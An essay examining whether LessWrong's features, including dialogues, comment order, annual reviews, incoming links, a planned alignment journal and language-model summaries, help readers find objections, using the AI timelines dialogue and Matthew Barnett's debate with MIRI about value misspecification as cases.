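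People also disagreed about keeping the ticks private. Privacy spared users an open refusal, but one user thought it was a mistake. The only thing that ever stopped him from writing to somebody was the worry that the notification would annoy them, and the site now sent a notification anyway, without saying who was interested or why. Others worried that the ticks weren't private enough. The team had considered showing users some of the people who had ticked them, mixed in with others, so that seeing a name would raise the odds that the person had ticked them by no more than a factor of five. If Ruth thought there was a 2% chance that Owen had ticked her, seeing his name would raise it to about 9%. A critic cited research in which outsiders had identified people in supposedly anonymous data, and argued that a team making such judgements case by case would eventually get one wrong. The developer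 replied that a small team shouldn't spend time protecting such minor information from determined attackers.

Matching was little use once an argument had begun. Owen already knows who he disagrees with and what about, and he can message Ruth. Matching might have helped a reader who had spotted the flaw in Ruth's post but was too shy to write to her. One user said they would never message their top matches, who all knew so much more than they did, for fear of distracting them from alignment research.

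### A dispute about dates

The best-known dialogue is about when AI will transform the world. Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues, in *AI Timelines*, spent three hours on the question with Habryka as moderator. Besides Cotra, the participants were Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch. Habryka asked them when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people were then doing fully remotely. Their median answers were far apart, and two of the three later moved:

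| Participant | Median in 2023 | Later comment |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 years | Still expected human-level AI in 2027 |
| Cotra | 13 years | Much sooner than she had thought, because AI agents improved at tasks of a few hours almost twice as fast as she expected |
| Erdil | 40 years | 30 years |

The conversation partly identified the cruxes, the beliefs that would change a person's conclusion if those beliefs changed. Cotra and Kokotajlo both started from models that estimate how much computation advanced AI requires and when companies will be able to afford it. For a few years, companies could increase computation quickly by buying more of the available chips, but after that they would have to wait for the industry to build more factories. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would probably arrive during the fast period, whereas Cotra thought it more likely to arrive afterwards, which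 lengthened her timeline considerably.

Erdil disagreed for a different reason. He gave a 50% chance that he would look back in 30 years and find that a model of this sort had captured all or most of what mattered. If it had, he would roughly agree with Cotra. If it hadn't, he saw no other clear path to human-level AI and expected it to take much longer. Habryka restated this view, and Erdil called the restatement "basically right" but added one caveat. Cotra then objected that "more computation" covers many possible routes, from agents built out of language models to simulated evolution, and so deserved more weight than Erdil was giving it. The exchange lets a reader see that much of the gap between 13 years and 40 comes from Erdil's 50% estimate.

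Kokotajlo also conceded a point to Cotra, who had argued that turning AI models into working products takes far more tedious effort than people expect. He answered "you are right about this, and I was wrong", and explained that he had assumed at least one company would pursue the fastest route with enthusiasm. He said this didn't change his view much, because the delay was a few years and didn't affect how much computation was needed. Unlike Ruth's readers, readers of this dialogue can find the concession on the same page as the claim it concerns, a few paragraphs after the argument that produced it, with Kokotajlo's own estimate of how much it matters.

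Habryka put a summary of both disputes at the top. According to the summary, the differences he had identified between Cotra and Kokotajlo "probably explain some but not most" of their disagreement. The body has headings for the main subjects, such as Hofstadter's law (the rule that everything takes longer than you expect) and Erdil's picture of a typical future. The summary and headings fix much of what makes arguments hard to find in a dialogue. The curation notice on the Alignment Forum's copy of *AI Timelines* praised the summary and the opening figures, because dialogues can be "a little tricky to wade through". But someone had to write the summary and headings. Participants in the 2021 MIRI conversations also wrote running summaries, and still argued over their wording.

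The three also tried to make their disagreement testable. Kokotajlo sketched a scenario in stages, and each estimated how likely human-level AI would be if a given stage came true. In the fourth stage, millions of people treat an AI agent as a coworker, and researchers at the leading companies get about twice as much done. If that happened, Kokotajlo would give a 90% chance of human-level AI within roughly two and a half years, Cotra 75%, and Erdil 30% (up from 6%).

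Kokotajlo revisited the scenario in 2026 and judged that the world was roughly at stage four, a few months late, though he accepted that one could argue for stage three. Erdil no longer remembered what he had taken stage four to mean when he gave his 30%. He thought he must have had something more impressive in mind, and noted that he had predicted the scenarios would be too vague to judge. Publishing the numbers was still worth doing, because otherwise nobody could have asked Erdil about his 30%.

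These later remarks are all in the comments, along with a proposal for a sharper test that Kokotajlo and Erdil worked out over dinner. The test was whether AI assistants would soon be able to replace the engineers Kokotajlo needed for his experiments. Kokotajlo thought this would probably happen within four years, and Erdil thought it probably wouldn't happen within fifteen. The dialogue itself still gives Erdil's estimate as 40 years, and readers have to search a long comment section to learn that he changed it to 30.

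Kokotajlo and others have since repeated the scenario exercise several times with other people. He reports that participants found the discussion less valuable than having to write out the future they considered most typical, so later versions mostly dropped it. This is only his account, but it raises some doubt about how much of the value came from the conversation.

The moderators also decided to curate a dialogue about whether people worried about AI should campaign in public, and how. The team member who wrote the notice thought LessWrong's users tended to find advocacy distasteful, and that much of this was bias. The writer distinguished that distaste from real arguments about the downsides of campaigning, such as the risk that it would damage the community's habits of careful reasoning. The writer also wanted a second dialogue to start from the question "how can we make this work?",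 which the first seems to have left largely unanswered. The team delayed the curation by a few days because dialogues looked broken in its emails.

### Chains, votes and interviews

Several users complained that a dialogue is a single chain of messages. If Ruth makes three points, Owen has to answer all three in one message, and she then has to answer everything he said about each. The messages soon become very long unless Ruth and Owen summarise or ignore some of the points. One user thought that most disagreements have a root cause, and that people would reach it faster if they could split the conversation into branches. Another had friends who didn't want to take part because dialogues had no branches.

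Ordinary comment threads already branch, but branches also need to rejoin when one point answers two of them. One user suggested a network in which a message could reply to several earlier ones, but then doubted that any design would beat a plain list with links and quotations. The user who had proposed branches agreed that most conversations would need them only a few times. In the dialogue about dates, headings and a firm moderator partly substituted for branches. When Erdil's objection to "wild" conclusions looked likely to take over the opening, he suggested leaving it and returning to the main question.

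Voting also differs, because readers vote on a dialogue as a whole rather than on each message. One user wanted votes on individual replies so that readers could skip to the best parts and decide whether to read the rest. The same user thought that dialogues earned too little karma for the effort they took. An experienced participant replied that every dialogue he had done had taken him much less time than almost any of his posts. The user saw that those dialogues had more karma than the ones they had seen before, and changed their mind about karma. They still thought that understanding another person's model of the world took a lot of work, and that some people might find it unusually easy.

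The missing votes make a rebuttal harder to find. If Owen made his decisive point two-thirds of the way through a dialogue, no score would mark it. But it would still appear right after the claim it answered, whereas sorting comments by karma can disrupt the order of the conversation.

Readers disagreed about the dialogues. One found them "generally low-quality to read", thought the good ones were more like interviews, in which a curious partner draws out someone who has something to say but finds it hard to write a post, and suggested dropping the name. Another had expected people to talk past each other in private jargon, at great length and with little thought for the audience. That sometimes happened, but this reader liked dialogues much more than expected because they showed where people's intuitions came from and made their other opinions easier to understand. A third found them useful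 for learning about unfamiliar areas and named the dialogue about dates as a favourite.

Perhaps these readers wanted different things. An interview is a good way to publish one person's view, and it might have suited someone who understood approval training but had never written about it. It is less likely to produce a strong objection, since the interviewer's job is to help. The format was never only for debates, since several people who volunteered as partners at the launch wanted to interview or be interviewed.

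### Who used it?

A LessWrong team member described dialogues as the "big focus" of a period when about six people were working on the site. The EA Forum copied the feature in November 2023 for a week of debates about charitable donations, and warned that it might remove dialogues if few people used them.

The community survey at the end of 2023 asked which of the site's features people knew how to use, and 389 people answered. The organiser estimated that about 20%, or roughly 80 people, knew how to make a dialogue, and pointed out that "New Dialogue" was just below "New Post" in the menu. That isn't a bad result for a feature only a few months old, since nearly two-thirds of respondents had never published a post of any kind. For comparison, about 40% had used GreaterWrong, the alternative interface, at least once.

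Knowledge of older features was patchy too. The organiser still didn't know how to ban a user from commenting on his posts, and discovered the site's dark mode only while writing the survey. A member of the LessWrong team didn't remember a feature for viewing reading history, and wondered whether the people who claimed to know how to use it had made it up. The 20% figure is only the share who knew how to start a dialogue. It doesn't measure how many started one, or how many of those found a partner and finished.

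There appears to be no published count of dialogues by year, so nobody outside the team can easily tell whether use grew or faded after the first months. The option to start a dialogue has moved at least twice. In March 2024 a user explained that it had moved to other people's profiles, beside the message button, and someone later reported that it was on a separate Dialogues page. The profile would suit Owen well, since he could invite Ruth from the page that lists her posts, but a newcomer would be less likely to find the option there than in the main menu.

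It is unclear whether users can still start a dialogue, or use the matching page, in October 2026. LessWrong replaced its post editor earlier in the year, as *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* explains, but kept the old one for existing posts and drafts. Two people can still argue in public without the dialogue format. A user can let anyone with the link edit an ordinary draft, so Ruth and Owen could write in the same draft, put their names above their own paragraphs and publish it as a post.

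## Do these features gather the argument or scatter it?

Ruth and Owen are invented, so a real dispute is a fairer test of how the features work together. In early October 2023 Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of MIRI should accept that part of the alignment problem had turned out easier than they once thought. All three replied, and people were still linking to his post more than two years later.

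### What the dispute was about

Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) is about what people should conclude from GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. Barnett observed that GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally does what people mean, even when their literal words say something else. He separated two problems:

1. Specifying a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would.
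2. Getting an AI system to care about maximising that function.

Barnett argued that MIRI's writers used to present both problems as hard. In a 2016 paper, for example, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used a scene from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called it fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett thought GPT-4 had made the first problem look much easier, because people would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good. He didn't claim that the second problem was easy.

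Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the hard part was shaping what it wants. The complexity of human values matters, in his view, because all that detail has to get into the system's preferences, which is harder and more dangerous than getting one simple thing in. Barnett answered that he had explicitly denied holding the view Yudkowsky was attacking.

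Another commenter then restated both positions in a summary that Barnett called "reasonably accurate". The summary put his point in a new way, saying that a very short piece of code can now refer to human values by telling the AI system to ask GPT what is good. A critic responded that a short piece of code could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered. Nobody thinks that would solve part of the alignment problem, the critic argued, so GPT-4 is good news only if someone can explain how to use it. Others rejected the comparison because a stranger on the phone is slower than the AI system and knows little about its decision, whereas a language model could be built into the system and share its information.

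### Where the argument went

Barnett had first made the argument in a comment on his Shortform page in April 2023. He later marked the comment as superseded and linked it to the post. The main contributions are now in at least six places:

| Place | Date | What a reader finds there |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett's Shortform page | April 2023 | His first version |
| Barnett's post | October 2023 | The full argument |
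| Comments under the post | From October 2023 | Yudkowsky's reply, Barnett's answer and the phone comparison |
| "AI #33", a newsletter post | 12 October 2023 | A reply to Barnett from the newsletter's author |
| "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", an early essay by Yudkowsky | 2024 | Yudkowsky's note on how to read the essay, and three comments that link to Barnett's post |
| Reviews under Barnett's post | About a year after publication | Barnett's restatement and other users' verdicts |

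The newsletter's author also posted a draft of his reply under Barnett's post. He wrote that GPT-4 learned from human feedback, so it gives answers people are likely to approve of after a moment's thought. For now, those answers mostly look like common sense, but he expected small errors in the target to matter again once a much more powerful system pursued it.

### Could a newcomer find the reply?

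The comment order is the feature that most helps a reader of Barnett's post find MIRI's response. Yudkowsky's reply is the first comment both on the Alignment Forum's page and in a July 2026 copy of the LessWrong page. But both sites cut it short with a "read more" link partway through the sentence where Yudkowsky gives the step he thinks Barnett missed. Readers who don't click see him say that Barnett is wrong, but not why. Barnett's answer comes next on LessWrong and one comment further down on the Forum.

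Tags and sequences would probably not have helped. The July 2026 copy of the post shows neither, but a saved copy can lose parts of a page, so the post may have tags. Any tags would lead readers to Barnett's claim, but readers would still have to find Yudkowsky's comment underneath.

The post finished 62nd in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, so it missed the special display for the top 50. The review still drew some useful comments on the post. Seth Herd called it "extremely important but not well executed" and thought the discussion had essentially failed to make progress, probably because of Barnett's confrontational tone. He thought the fictional dialogues between Doomimir and Simplicia had done much better at refining the key questions. Another reviewer put more of the blame on the people who replied, for attacking Barnett over claims he didn't make.

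Barnett hadn't changed his mind, but he agreed with Herd's verdict and wrote that he had been careless with his language. He also restated his argument more clearly. He wrote that many people on LessWrong around 2015 expected an AI system to pursue its stated goal rigidly, with disastrous results if the goal was even slightly wrong, and that current language models usually don't behave like that. A newcomer would benefit from reading this before the post, but it is in a comment written a year later.

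GreaterWrong's list of pages that link to the post covers April 2023 to December 2025. It has 24 entries, four of which seem to be repeats or copies on the EA Forum. That leaves 11 posts and 9 comments. The list is sorted by karma, so it opens with three annual surveys of alignment research, and the first of the comments under "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" is 12th. The list doesn't show which entries disagree with Barnett.

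A newcomer could therefore find the main reply quickly, mostly because of the comment order. But this is only one debate, and an unusually easy case, because the reply came from LessWrong's founder and many people were likely to read and vote on it. An equally good objection from a new user might have ended up far down the page.

### Links and later judgements

One person in the debate wished that "all of these past conversations were archived to a common place", which is almost exactly what these features are supposed to provide. That person, quoted by a commenter on MIRI's side, wanted to search the archive for proof that they had always expected superintelligences to be good at prediction.

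Stable web addresses already make some of this possible. Barnett supported his reading of MIRI with talks, papers, essays and a 2010 comment in which Yudkowsky praised the line that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Anyone who doubted Barnett could check what Yudkowsky had written. One reviewer thought rereading was better than relying on memory, because someone who read the early essays in 2024 would know what they said better than someone who had read them in 2008.

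Wiki pages gave the two sides a text to argue from. Barnett couldn't find a short definition of the "value identification problem" in MIRI's papers, so he took one from Arbital. A critic still thought he was using terms like "specification problem" differently from everyone else. But Barnett could quote his source and ask the critic to choose among three objections: that his definition wasn't MIRI's, that GPT-4 had made no real progress on the problem, or that solving the problem wouldn't be enough.

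That much comes from the debate itself, and the rest of the case that these features gather the argument follows from how they work. A review puts a later judgement on the same page as the original claim, so readers don't have to guess that one exists. A list of incoming links grows without an editor, as long as writers link to what they discuss.

### More places to look

The same debate can also be used to argue that these features scatter the argument. Each new format gave people another place to continue it, and they used Shortform, a post, its comments, a newsletter, an old essay and the annual review. The page for Barnett's post connects them fairly well, but none of the six gives an agreed account of which points the two sides settled. The closest is probably the commenter's summary, which only Barnett publicly endorsed.

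People also repeated themselves. In another comment, Barnett described having "surprisingly many conversations" in which he would claim that language models actually carry out people's intentions, someone would reply that MIRI had never doubted that AI could understand human values, and they would start again. Better archives or more links might not have fixed this, because people can miss a point even on a page they have open. One reader of the post admitted that their eyes had "sort of glazed over" the passage where Barnett drew the distinction he cared about.

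The two sites can also give readers different impressions of who has the better argument. LessWrong shows three answers beneath the comment comparing GPT-4 to a phone call, including the one about the stranger's lack of information. The Forum shows the comment but none of the answers, so a researcher who reads only the Forum could easily conclude that nobody had one.

Judging by the rules, the karma system probably favours scattering, because authors can earn karma from new posts and comments but not from likes on a wiki page. Owen could spend a free evening writing a new comment about approval training and receive 20 karma. Reducing the old forty-comment argument to three sentences on a wiki page would help future readers more but earn him no karma. Nobody seems to have measured how much this affects what people write, and some will do the unrewarded work anyway, as the volunteers who tagged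 the archive did.

Several users have complained about the result. In an open feedback thread in December 2023, one wrote that "stuff gets lost" and called this part of a worldwide problem of indexing archives. Another felt a strong incentive to be timely "at the cost of timelessness".

### Why conversations stop

The user who complained about timeliness said that comments on a new post usually get a response, while comments on a post more than two weeks old often get none, so careful comments feel wasted. The user felt their only options were to join the discussion the same week as everyone else or to talk to themselves. If Owen needs three weeks to work out what is wrong with Ruth's post, he may reasonably decide not to write it down.

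In a discussion about keeping conversations going, one participant made a similar estimate. They pointed out that LessWrong already notifies a post's commenters of new comments, but that these readers, who are the most likely to reply, choose to ignore the notifications after about two weeks. If that is right, late comments go unanswered because people have moved on, not because they fail to notice them.

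Users have offered other explanations. One suggested that many authors may be introverts who see answering questions as a chore rather than the reward for writing a post. Another had once enjoyed long, deep threads on LessWrong but now gave up sooner, partly from being busy and partly from no longer expecting a productive conversation. A third thought that a growing share of the top-ranking users couldn't be bothered to engage with arguments and wrote in the style of manifestos. These are individual impressions from a thread that asked for complaints, but a debate can stop for any of these reasons while both sides still have more to say.

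The user who had started the discussion about longer conversations proposed two changes to the site:

- The homepage would have a short "Ongoing Discussions" section with three posts, which readers could expand to see more. Unlike curated posts, which might be gone the next day, these would stay for a long time so that people knew the conversation was meant to continue.
- Each post would have a space above the comments where people could pledge to keep discussing it. Authors might also hold office hours.

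The other participant thought these were steps in the right direction but doubted that they would be enough. Readers who were happy with the homepage would lose some space on it, and few people felt strongly that anything was wrong. If users first came to see short-lived conversations as a problem, small prompts on the site could help. Otherwise, the site would have to push long discussions on people aggressively. The proposer was persuaded that the question was "much more social than technical" and suggested starting with a post on why longer conversations would be good. The other participant thought both sides mattered, because people have to want to do something and the site has to make it easy, but wanted to find out first why authors weren't already doing something similar. The proposer agreed that talking to users should come before the post.

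If Ruth had held an office hour, promising to answer comments again a month after publishing, Owen would have had time to prepare his objection and a reason to expect a reply. She might even have conceded under the right post.

The annual review could also restart a lapsed conversation, but only if somebody comments first. One user regretted not doing so for a post about whether early AI systems should model humans, realising afterwards that a quick, pithy comment might have started a larger discussion and led others to write better reviews.

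### How would anyone measure it?

After the LessWrong team spent a quarter trying to increase the karma people earned on the site, a critic with start-up experience told them that this was almost pointless without A/B tests, in which a site shows a change to half of its visitors and compares them with the other half. Growth had been 40% over the previous quarter, up from 20% the quarter before. One team member thought this suggested that the work had had some effect, but the critic thought it looked like a typical quarter.

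Habryka answered that A/B tests would have been no use for most of what the team had built, because social features such as Shortform, subscriptions and automatic crossposting don't really work when only half of the users have them. If half of LessWrong couldn't see Shortform comments, the people writing them would have a smaller audience, and the test wouldn't measure the finished feature. He thought a site would need a much larger and more divided audience to test features like these.

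The critic accepted that large features were poorly suited to testing but recommended testing their details, such as the wording of a button or the order of posts on the homepage. In the critic's experience, tiny changes sometimes raised a measure by 25% or 50%, and nobody could predict which ones would. A team member found this fairly persuasive and expected to try it before long, but pointed out that the team didn't know which measures were right, so they couldn't settle the most important questions by testing.

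The second difficulty is more serious for buried arguments. Karma, clicks and reading time are easy to count, but Ruth's post could do well on all three while misleading all its readers. These counts don't show whether readers of a claim also find the best reply to it, which is what matters.

Researchers could measure that without changing the live site. They might choose 50 old posts that each have a known strong objection somewhere on LessWrong. They would have to identify the objections by reading whole threads and asking the participants, because relying on the features being tested could leave them with only the objections that are easy to find. They would then recruit 200 people who didn't know the debates and give each one post and twenty minutes. Half would see the ordinary page, and half a copy with one addition, such as a three-sentence summary of the dispute.

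The researchers shouldn't tell these readers that an objection exists, since ordinary readers don't know that either. They could ask whether the post's conclusion holds up and why, then count how many people found the objection and described it correctly. If 40% succeeded with the ordinary page and 60% with the summary, about 100 people in each group would give the study roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Habryka's problem wouldn't arise, because nobody in the study writes comments that other people need to see.

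This would show whether a summary helps readers, but not whether anyone would keep writing summaries after the study ended. To find that out, the team would have to track real pages for a year or two and count how many stayed up to date.

### A journal for alignment research

One alternative is to move some of the argument out of the forum. *An Alignment Journal* announces plans for a peer-reviewed journal of alignment research, with Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay as managing editors. The organisers think that forums and preprint servers are faster than existing journals and conferences but usually lack their quality checks and institutional standing. They also think trends and hype can leave good work on forums without proper review. They plan to start with conceptual and theoretical research that deserves a more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine learning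 conference.

The journal would pay and name its reviewers, and provide citations, archival records and stable indexing. The most promising part for buried arguments is the "reviewer abstract", published with each accepted paper, in which the reviewers would briefly explain who the paper is for, what it contributes and what its caveats are. If Ruth submitted her argument and a reviewer spotted the flaw Owen found, the paper would either change before publication or carry the objection on its first page. The organisers decided against publishing the whole review discussion, which they considered "undigested", so readers wouldn't have to work through forty comments.

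But reviewers write this guide before publication, and Ruth may not change her mind until a year later. The announcement doesn't describe a regular way to add later objections, although the organisers promised much more detail. The journal would also handle only papers, so an argument like Barnett's, about what a few people meant in essays and talks years earlier, might never be submitted in its present form.

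The journal could also scatter the argument further, and the organisers acknowledge a version of this risk. They warn that poor execution could create a "status-chasing bottleneck" or make good alignment research harder to pick out, and that poor coordination with other projects could hurt the field. They plan to publish figures on speed, reviewers' workload and authors' satisfaction, and to keep accepted papers online even if the journal closes. They ask readers to discuss the announcement on LessWrong, although it also appears on the project's blog. If the journal treats its papers the same way, a paper and the replies to it will be on different sites from the start.

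### Asking a language model

Readers could also ask a language model to search the archive and summarise the results. The journal plans to use such models, but as editorial assistants that flag errors, suggest reviewers and warn authors about likely objections. There appears to be no published test of how well language models find hard-to-find arguments on LessWrong.

Models ought to be good at parts of this job. A model that reads a whole thread doesn't depend on the comment order or stop at a "read more" link. It can also match an objection to a claim when the two share few words, so it might find Owen's comment even though he never wrote "shutdown". Ruth's concession under the post on computing budgets would be harder to find, but a model with access to everything she had written might find that too.

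Summaries are riskier. Barnett maintained that all three people from MIRI had misread him. Another commenter replied that his real claim was so close to the one they attacked that they hadn't misrepresented him badly. If a model were asked who won, its answer would depend on which view of this dispute it adopted, and a newcomer who saw only the answer couldn't tell. Linking each sentence of the summary to its source comment would help readers check it against the original words. The model would also need comments from both sites, because the Forum's page has the phone comparison but no reply to it.
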